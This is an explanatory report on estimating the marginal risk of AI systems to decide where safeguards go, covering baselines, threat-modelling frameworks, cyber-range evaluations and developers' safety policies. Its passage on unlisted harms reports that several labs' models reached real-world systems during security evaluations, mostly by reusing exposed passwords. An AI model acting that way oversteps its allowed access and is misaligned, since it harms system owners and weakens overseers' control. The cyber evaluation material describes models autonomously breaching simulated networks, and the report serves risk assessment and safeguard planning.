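# Quantifying the marginal risk of AI systems to decide where safeguards should go

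## What marginal risk means

The marginal risk of an AI system is the harm it adds beyond what would have happened without it. Fraud, computer break-ins, bad medical advice and car crashes all existed before AI, so the total harm in any of these fields is a poor guide to what AI contributes. To isolate that contribution, analysts compare a world with the system to one without it. AI developers use the comparison to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. Their critics also use it, often to argue that the developers chose the wrong worlds to compare.

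Much of the current usage comes from a dispute about models that anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk these models add beyond that of closed models and older technology. Earlier researchers had shown that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was on the open internet, so the finding did not by itself show that the model added risk. They proposed a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk.

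### Risk, baseline and the subtraction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a collaboration of more than 100 experts, defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of each outcome that could happen in a year by its loss, then add up the results. The sum is the expected annual harm, in dollars, injuries or deaths.

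Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever its cause. Some industries set limits on it directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

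Marginal risk is a difference between two such totals:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm under the baseline*

The baseline is the world the analyst chooses to compare against. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists several that AI companies use: unaided human performance, the models available at some past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Companies do not agree on which to use, and the choice can completely change the result, so a marginal-risk figure can't be interpreted unless its baseline is stated.

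Marginal risk depends on context, which includes who uses the system, what they use it for, and the access, tools and surroundings that affect harm. The same chatbot may add almost nothing to the risks in a supervised clinic but a good deal to the risks facing a teenager who talks to it alone at night. An analyst therefore has to calculate marginal risk separately for each context.

"Marginal" here means additional, as in the economists' term "marginal cost", rather than minor, so a marginal risk can be enormous. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models in early 2024 to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because a model tuned to one person's likeness let non-experts make images that had once required skill with Photoshop. They expected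 these risks to change as models and defences developed.

A small marginal risk does not prove that a model is safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that small increases over successive releases can compound into a large rise in total risk, even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

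### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering two kinds of fraud, scam e-mail and phone calls in a cloned voice. For each kind, a year is either ordinary or bad, and the AI system changes only the chance of a bad year. The figures below are invented.

| | Scam e-mail | Cloned-voice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in an ordinary year | $900 million | $2 million |
| Loss in a bad year | $1,400 million | $62 million |
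| Chance of a bad year, baseline | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a bad year, with the AI system | 22% | 50% |
| Expected annual harm, baseline | $1,000 million | $5 million |
| Expected annual harm, with the AI system | $1,010 million | $32 million |
| Marginal risk | $10 million | $27 million |

Scam e-mail still causes more than thirty times as much total harm as cloned voices, but the AI system adds nearly three times as much harm through cloned voices as through scam e-mail. Suppose the developer can afford one safeguard, which costs $8 million a year and removes half of the harm the system adds to whichever problem it targets. It would prevent $13.5 million of harm if used against cloned voices, but only $5 million, less than its cost, if used against scam e-mail. A developer who ranked the two problems by total harm would wrongly use the safeguard against scam e-mail.

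The rate of growth is also not enough to decide where the safeguard should go. If cloned-voice fraud had started at $1 million and grown by the same factor, the system would have added about $5 million, and e-mail would be the better place for the safeguard.

### Capability, uplift and harm

People arguing about AI danger often conflate what a model can do, how much it helps a person, and how much harm follows. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

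Capability is what the model can do. Developers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and with red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous output from the model. Capability testing is fast and repeatable, and according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it is the dominant method of risk analysis for general-purpose AI. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that red-teamers usually stop once harmful text appears, without asking whether anyone could act on it, and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

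Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than a control group does without it. To distinguish uplift from capability, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. If the AI alone does as well as the people using it, they are merely passing on its output. If people using the AI do no better than people with ordinary tools, there is no uplift, even if the model is very capable.

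*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how loosely organisations use the word "uplift". The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while Britain's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. On the rare occasions when OpenAI used the word, it meant improvement from one model version to the next, which is a change in capability and involves no human.

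Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. The ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare very different tasks. It is infinite when people can do a task only with AI, and they treat such cases as needing the closest scrutiny. For marginal risk, though, the ratio can mislead because it doesn't show how many extra successes an AI system produces. A system that raises a success rate from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5 and adds four successes per hundred attempts, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.5 and adds twenty.

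Harm is the injury or loss that actually occurs, and many things can keep uplift from causing it. A model may help a criminal write better phishing e-mails, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that filters in e-mail services and operating systems can catch such messages whether a human or a machine wrote them. More generally, Tse and colleagues consider a model's capability alongside who might misuse it, where people deploy it and how well society can absorb the damage, so the same capability can be tolerable in one society and unacceptable in another.

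Harm can also rise while capability and uplift stay the same. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model that offers bad health advice, where the damage probably grows with the number of users. Nobody in this example is trying to do harm, so a study of how much the model helps wrongdoers would miss that damage.

AI companies mostly write their safety rules in terms of capability. Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies usually apply a set of protections once a model reaches a set level of ability. They object that this treats capability as a proxy for risk and often leaves out outside conditions such as the threat landscape. The protections then become hard to justify or adjust, because nobody has linked them to a specific way people could be harmed.

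### Why differences are easier than totals

Williams and colleagues explain that estimating total harm seldom works, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and there is little data about them. A comparison can still be informative when the totals are unknown.

Suppose that *N* people attempt a certain crime each year, that a share *p* of them succeed, and that each success causes a loss of *L* dollars. The expected annual harm is *N* × *p* × *L*. If the AI system raises the success rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and changes nothing else, its marginal risk is *N* × *L* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀). Losses from causes that the system does not affect cancel out, so nobody has to estimate them. An experiment that measures the two success rates is enough to show whether the system makes things worse. Calculating the added harm in dollars also requires estimates of *N* and *L*, and if the system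 leads more people to attempt the crime, *N* changes too.

Measuring marginal risk helps even where no one knows the right answer. For example, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports that AI–human pairs scoring bids for contracts were slightly more consistent than pairs of humans.

European transport regulators have a rule based on this kind of comparison, known in French as *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A 2017 French decree applies a nearly identical principle to metros and trams. Any new system must give passengers, staff and third parties an overall level of safety at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of comparable systems.

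STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, explains in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) how a builder can show that a new system is at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. The builder may follow recognised engineering rules, compare the new system with one already running, or analyse the risk of each possible accident explicitly. Comparison saves work because the builder doesn't have to repeat existing safety demonstrations, and only has to list every difference between the old and new systems and deal with each.

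STRMTG attaches strict conditions to the shortcut. The reference system must be of the same type, such as a metro for a metro, and must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect. A new system can't be approved on the grounds that it matches an unsafe one. Builders may not count the safety gained when travellers switch from the roads to the new line, since that would lower the standard for every later system. They also may not offset a higher risk of derailment or fire with a lower risk to individual pedestrians, although a plain sum of expected harm would allow it. If the design is so new that no reference system exists, the builder has to do the explicit risk analysis.

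AI developers have adopted the comparison without most of its conditions. Their models rarely have two years of stable operation, and developers have no agreed reference system. Under the French standard, a frontier model seems closer to the novel design than to another tram.

### What the estimates are for

A safeguard is any measure that lowers harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring its users or limiting who gets access. Safeguards take money and time, and they get in the way of people who mean no harm. Kapoor and colleagues note that using a model to look for software vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse, because defenders look for them too, and a developer that blocks every such request blocks defenders along with attackers. So a developer wants to know where a safeguard would prevent the most harm relative to the money and time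 it takes and the harmless use it obstructs.

Marginal risk, measured against a world without the system, is useful because it is the most risk that a safeguard on the system can remove. In the invented example, even a perfect safeguard against scam e-mail would save only $10 million of the $1,010 million lost, since fraudsters would have taken the rest anyway. The marginal risk that remains once the safeguards are working is the residual risk.

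Tse and colleagues propose a rough version of this matching for models released to the public. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them gets standardised tests, and one well below them gets lighter treatment. The scheme is practical, but its tiers compare capabilities, so it has the weakness that Ziosi and colleagues identified. Marginal risk estimates also cover only the risk side of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues say their own framework offers no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it.

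Estimating marginal risk correctly matters most for an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. Its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it, and users can remove its built-in refusals with a little further training. A company that underestimates the marginal risk of a closed model can add a filter the following week, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test, before release, the most dangerous version of the model that a well-resourced outsider could make.

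## Describing the context and the path to harm

Marginal risk depends on context, so an analyst has to describe the context before measuring the risk. The description covers who would cause the harm, how they would do it and what limits them now. It also covers the harm pathway, which is the sequence of steps from someone's use of the system to an injury or loss. If the description is vague, every later estimate is unreliable, because experts estimating the risk of "cyberattack" may have different attacks in mind.

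### The six-step framework

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They wrote it for open-weight models, but most of it also applies to closed ones.

An analyst starts by identifying the threat, which takes more than saying that criminals might misuse a model. The analyst has to specify the kind of misuse, who would carry it out, how they would do it, and what resources they have, since a lone hacker and a state agency work in different ways.

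The next two steps describe the world without the model. One covers the existing risk, or how much of this harm people already cause by other means. The other covers existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing images of child sexual abuse.

The analyst waits until then to look for evidence that the model adds risk. Often it adds almost none, because the same help is available elsewhere or existing defences already stop the attack. The risk is serious when the model makes a new kind of harm possible, or produces so much of an old kind that the defences fail. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated images of child abuse, which could overwhelm the police.

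The fifth step is to judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders can adapt, sometimes by using the same models as attackers, for example to detect machine-written disinformation. Last, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve, how cheap they will become to run and how fast criminals will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published analyses of misuse, covering spear-phishing (scam messages written for a particular victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake intimate images and child abuse images. Six of the seven were incomplete. They weren't necessarily wrong, but none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society. The gaps also helped explain why the debate had been so heated, because researchers had analysed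 different steps under different assumptions and then argued about the conclusions. With only one analysis for each kind of misuse, the sample is too small to show how good the wider literature was, and because all seven date from 2023 or earlier, it is no guide to later research.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the framework besides its omission of the benefits of releasing a model. It covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. It can also show that several companies need to act together without giving them any reason to do so. For instance, reducing fake intimate images would require the developers of open models to coordinate with social media platforms and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share modified models.

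### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for both automated vulnerability detection and fake intimate images. They concluded that the marginal risk was low for vulnerability detection and considerable for fake intimate images.

Automated vulnerability detection means using software to find flaws in other software. Everyone from individual hackers to states does it. Attackers have a natural advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. This was true long before language models, when attackers already used free kits such as Metasploit and fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders could run the same tools on their own code first, layer their protections so that one flaw didn't expose everything, and pay outsiders to report bugs. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers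 had successfully used an open model to automate the work, although sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it. Meanwhile, language models were helping defenders by extending the reach of a popular fuzzing tool and explaining malicious code on Google's VirusTotal service.

Fake intimate images of real people also predate open models. Face-swapping tools were already popular, and users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The makers are usually individuals or online groups who target people they know as well as public figures. In this case, though, open models let unskilled people do something new, and there were already victims.

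The defences were also poor. Many image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody can stop them from spreading. A nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms, but people can still share them through encrypted or anonymous channels. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more realistic to crack down on the distribution of the images, and of models tuned to make them, than on the underlying image models.

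The verdicts differ mainly because of what defenders can do. A company can run a bug-finding model on its own software before attackers do, but a woman can't protect herself from fake images by owning an image generator.

Neither verdict applies to related kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues point out that writing malware is also a cybersecurity risk but needs its own analysis, and they complain that researchers often lump such threats together.

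### The cyber verdict in 2026

The judgment that vulnerability detection posed a low marginal risk depended on three assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated: defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, they would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By the end of 2026 these assumptions look doubtful.

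The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's earlier ranges, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came less than eight months later. Zero Energy is a harder range with stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave any way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded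 in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months designing and securing the range, and its chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public can't do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

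The test also measured capability rather than marginal risk, and both Astra models are closed, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had assessed open ones. Results without safeguards still give some idea of what an equally capable open model could do, since its users could remove the safeguards.

Breaking into a network takes more than finding a flaw in a program, so other tests come closer to the original question. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

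Evidence from real attacks now partly fills the gap that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC attributed much of the rise to attackers combining hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and according to the NCSC their tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the earlier formula, it seems to have raised the number of attempts more than the chance that each one succeeds.

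Defenders have gained as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which the NCSC's chief executive said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. But in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon is right, better access to tools is no longer enough to keep defenders ahead.

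The verdict of low marginal risk is no longer reliable for current models. The marginal risk now depends on whether attackers exploit software flaws faster than defenders fix them, which can't be determined from test scores or patch counts. The verdict on intimate images has held up better because it depended on the fact that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is still true of newer models.

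### From 560 scenarios to nine

Vulnerability detection is one of hundreds of narrow topics within cybercrime. Nobody can analyse them all in this much detail, so analysts have to choose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way of choosing, developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. It defines each scenario by its actor, target and method of attack.

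Existing lists are the preferred starting point for describing the level of a cyber operation, the target sector and the kind of attack. RAND grades cyber operations on a five-point scale, from amateur attempts by hobbyists to top-priority operations by the most capable states. Governments publish lists of critical infrastructure sectors, and the US list has 16. An earlier study of real incidents sorted attacks into seven kinds. Combining the three lists gives 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations.

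The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), reduces the field to nine scenarios. It groups the sectors into four types of target, such as critical infrastructure or organisations that hold a lot of money and data. Targets of the same type have similar weaknesses and are attacked for similar reasons. The paper also replaces most of the seven kinds of attack with whole sequences that end in a loss, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A category like phishing describes only one step, and a phishing e-mail does no damage until the attacker uses the password it captures.

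They then applied four rules:

- Prefer scenarios that have been common in the past.
- Drop unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- Keep only those where AI should make a real difference to the success, number or ambition of attacks.
- Remove near-duplicates.

The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing e-mails to states stealing secrets. Those in between cover data theft, the sale of access to hacked networks, attacks that take a service offline by flooding it with traffic, ransomware and the sabotage of infrastructure. Ransomware and sabotage each appear twice, once with a small target and once with a large one, so that the analysts can see whether AI helps attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

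This is a sensible way to find where AI matters most, but it makes the nine scenarios a biased sample. The third rule removes scenarios where AI makes little difference, so applying the average increase across the nine to all cybercrime would probably overestimate the effect. Murray and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they say that anyone who wants to set a limit on total risk must first work out how each modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents.

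Distinguishing the actor, target and method is useful outside cybersecurity too. A pupil might use a model to make a fake intimate image that humiliates a classmate, and a gang might use the same model to make such images and extort money from strangers. The school can identify and discipline the pupil, but the gang may be in another country and needs a way to collect the money. A bank that blocks suspicious payments would hinder the gang but wouldn't help the classmate.

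Murray and colleagues intend their method for assessing the risk of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, which have no single attacker or victim.

### Dividing a scenario into steps

Each scenario then needs a path to harm. Murray and colleagues take the three quantities in the earlier formula (the number of actors, their chance of success and the loss from each success) and add a fourth, the number of attempts each actor makes in a year. Counting actors and attempts separately helps because AI might draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster, and each problem would need different safeguards. For example, banning suspicious new accounts might deter beginners, while limits on how much one account can do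 would slow down experienced attackers.

The chance of success is the hardest to estimate, so they split it further into the stages of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They include a stage only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, and they try not to count the same failure at two stages.

Analysts have to judge how far to divide a scenario, and they can divide it too little or too much. A scenario divided too little is too broad to estimate. For example, an expert asked for the chance that criminals will use AI to rob a bank's customers has to consider all at once who the criminals are, how they would get in and how the bank would respond. The estimate will be unreliable, and even a correct one wouldn't show which stage a safeguard should target. Narrow stages are also easier to match to tests of AI models, which usually measure narrow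 skills.

A scenario can also be so detailed that experts imagine different events. Murray and colleagues warn that their separate estimates may then not describe any coherent attack when combined. For example, one expert might imagine criminals getting in with a stolen password, while another imagines them exploiting a software flaw. When both estimate how likely the intruders are to escape notice, they are answering different questions, and averaging their answers won't fix that.

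Describing the path to harm in detail also leaves things out, because an expert who works through a list of methods will ignore whatever isn't on it. If the question is simply whether a state agency could get into a network, the expert can rely on the record of such agencies getting in by one method or another.

Small errors in the estimates for each stage also compound. If an attack has ten stages and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. If the experts put each stage at 80%, their estimate for the whole attack falls to about 11%, which understates the risk by more than two-thirds.

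Murray and colleagues keep dividing the path to harm into smaller stages until an expert could reasonably estimate each one. They stop earlier if the choice of sub-stages would introduce more error than it removed, which typically happens when there are data on how often attackers succeed at a stage but not on how they do it.

### What to measure in each context

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed only deliberate misuse, but ordinary products need the same kind of description.

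| Context | Who acts | What limits the harm now | Unit of harm | Best kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Anyone from hobbyists to state agencies | Attackers' skill and time; patches and layered defences | Dollars lost; injuries and deaths if infrastructure fails | Incident reports; tests on realistic networks, such as AISI's |
| Biological weapons | Individuals, groups or states that want to cause an outbreak | Materials, laboratory skill and, perhaps less, information | Deaths and illnesses | Trials that compare people using AI with people using the internet |
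| Fraud | Individual scammers and organised gangs | Time spent on each victim; e-mail filters; bank checks | Dollars lost and number of victims | Reported losses; experiments on how many people respond |
| Intimate imagery | Acquaintances, online groups and extortionists | Takedowns by platforms; laws; very little skill | People depicted, and the severity of what follows | Documented cases; surveys of victims |
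| Persuasion | Governments, campaigners and companies | The cost of reaching people; existing opinions; platforms' rules | People who act differently as a result | Experiments against human-written messages, with later follow-up |
| Medical advice | Patients, carers and clinicians | Review by a clinician, where there is one | Injuries and deaths, minus those prevented | Trials that track what patients decide and what happens to them |
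| Companion chatbots | Users, especially isolated or young ones | Family and friends; age limits | Serious distress, self-harm and deaths, minus those prevented | Trials that vary use at random; long-term follow-up |

The quality of the evidence varies widely across these contexts. For cyberattacks and fraud, there are plenty of figures on total losses, but it is hard to tell which losses involved AI. For biological weapons, there are almost no attacks to count. Murray and colleagues note that this scarcity sets an upper limit on how common such attacks can have been. It doesn't limit how common they could become with better AI.

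The column on current limits is the most likely to change an estimate. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information relevant to a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. If practical work is harder than finding facts, a model that only supplies facts adds little risk, however accurate it is. A model that could guide someone through the practical work could add more, but a test of factual knowledge would not distinguish between the two.

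An AI system that provides medical advice or companionship can both cause and prevent harm. A chatbot might wrongly tell one patient to stay at home but persuade another to go to hospital in time. An estimate of marginal risk includes both patients, whereas counting only the first measures the absolute harm from bad advice.

For persuasion, the mistake to avoid is ending the path to harm too early. A message that changes someone's answer on a questionnaire hasn't yet harmed anybody. The analyst has to follow the path to something the person does, such as buying a worthless product, and check that the message's effect lasts until then.

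### Harms nobody listed

An estimate leaves out any harm that isn't in the scenarios chosen for it. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours scenarios that were common in the past. Their example of what it could miss is an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm. They thought the bias might be acceptable because they were looking only twelve months ahead, when new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk.

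Martin reported that by the following summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. All nine scenarios start with a human attacker who wants to do damage, so they didn't cover these events, which involved no such attacker. Murray and colleagues may still have been right that such events would make up little of the year's total damage. But a developer who had used only those nine scenarios to place safeguards would have concentrated on malicious customers and might have neglected its own test environment.

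No procedure guarantees a complete list of scenarios. Working backwards from victims as well as forwards from attackers helps, because someone who starts with "a hospital loses its records" may think of causes that someone who starts with "a criminal gang uses a chatbot" would miss. Developers can also keep a category for incidents that fit none of their scenarios, and write a new scenario when incidents accumulate there.

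### Units that cannot be compared

Murray and colleagues measure all cyber harm in US dollars, while recognising that attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm and even deaths. Using dollars makes the nine scenarios easy to compare and works well for ransomware against an ordinary business. It works less well for sabotage of a water plant, which may look less harmful than a large fraud unless the estimate includes a dollar value for the lives at risk.

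Even within one context, the choice of unit can change the result. A count of fake intimate images can be much higher than a count of the people in them, because one person may appear in hundreds. The number of people is usually the better measure, since the hundredth image of someone probably adds less harm than the first.

Across contexts, analysts should record each harm in its own unit first and convert it only when a decision requires it. Often a rough conversion is enough. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent $20 million in fraud losses, and the other would prevent the creation of fake intimate images of 4,000 people. The safeguards would prevent equal harm if the harm to each person depicted is valued at $5,000. The developer therefore needs to know only whether that harm is worth more or less than $5,000, not its exact value.

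## Choosing the baseline

Once analysts have described a context and its path to harm, they have to choose what to compare the AI system with. They can compare it with a world without AI, or with one where another company already offers an equally capable model.

### Five baselines

Suppose people who attempt a certain harmful task succeed 12% of the time with a developer's new model. The table uses invented figures to show how much the model adds to their success rate under five baselines.

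| Baseline | Success rate under the baseline | Added by the new model | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10 points | Whether to use AI for an activity at all |
| The best AI of a fixed past year | 3% | 9 points | Whether the total risk from AI has become too high |
| The developer's previous model | 8% | 4 points | Whether an upgrade needs new tests or safeguards |
| The best open-weight model | 9% | 3 points | How strongly to protect the new model from theft |
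| A competitor's closed model | 11% | 1 point | Whether holding the model back would help if nobody else did the same |

The model is the same in every row, but the risk it appears to add ranges from 1 percentage point to 10.

A baseline without AI works for a hospital deciding whether to offer its patients a chatbot. It is harder to define for deliberate misuse, because defenders use AI too. If an analyst assumes that criminals have no AI but banks keep their AI fraud detection, the baseline harm will be lower, and the marginal risk higher, than if neither side has AI. The analyst has to state which assumption they made.

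Developers and researchers who use a fixed past year as the baseline often choose 2023. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains the company's rules for catastrophic risks, one threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on what a team could do with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The baseline here is today's world with older models, not the world of 2023. Subtracting 2023's fraud losses from this year's, for example, would attribute to AI the effects of everything else that has changed since, such as the number of people who bank online.

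The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to use, because the developer has full access to it and can run the same tests on both models. But the comparison measures only the change between them, so a new model that is no worse than a dangerous old one can still be dangerous.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one, so criminals may soon lose the help they get from a closed model but will keep the help they get from an open one. They see some value in comparing a new model with others already available, but they oppose using this as the only test. They object most strongly when a developer justifies an open release by comparing it with its own previous open release, because each irreversible release is then used to justify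 the next.

### What the companies allow

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, although it may include the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the already available models that increase risk the most. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which kind they used.

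Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, looked for comparisons with competitors in published frameworks for managing severe risks. Thirteen organisations had published such frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

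OpenAI's rule was the most detailed. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

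OpenAI may soon replace this rule. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company considered the framework unsuited to the systems it was building. But OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

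Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it lower the security around a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta's February 2025 framework includes the comparison in its definition of the "critical" threshold, which a model reaches only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the scenario could occur with the other model. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

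Microsoft and Amazon were less explicit. Microsoft considered how much a model added to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon looked for a material gain over public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may all have revised their rules since Williams and colleagues reviewed them.

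Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, which had committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of others from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

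Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this was less of a reversal than it looked, because the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), prefers honesty about such constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

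Anthropic attached conditions to its use of marginal risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument that its contribution is small plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

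Competitors can also push Anthropic's standards up. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and to delay until it can do so. Neither promise applies when some competitors are close behind and careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

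European law does not settle which baseline companies should use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI distinguishes safety measures from security measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. Williams and colleagues read the Code as letting companies compare their models with open-weight models when they decide on security. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. They found it less clear whether companies may use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures.

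### The case for a competitor baseline

If a competitor already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, a company's own safeguard may prevent very little harm, because a criminal refused by one model can use the other. The safeguard can still be expensive. Constantin reported that the new monitoring OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs increases the computing power they need by roughly 20%. A company that bears such a cost alone may fall behind its competitors.

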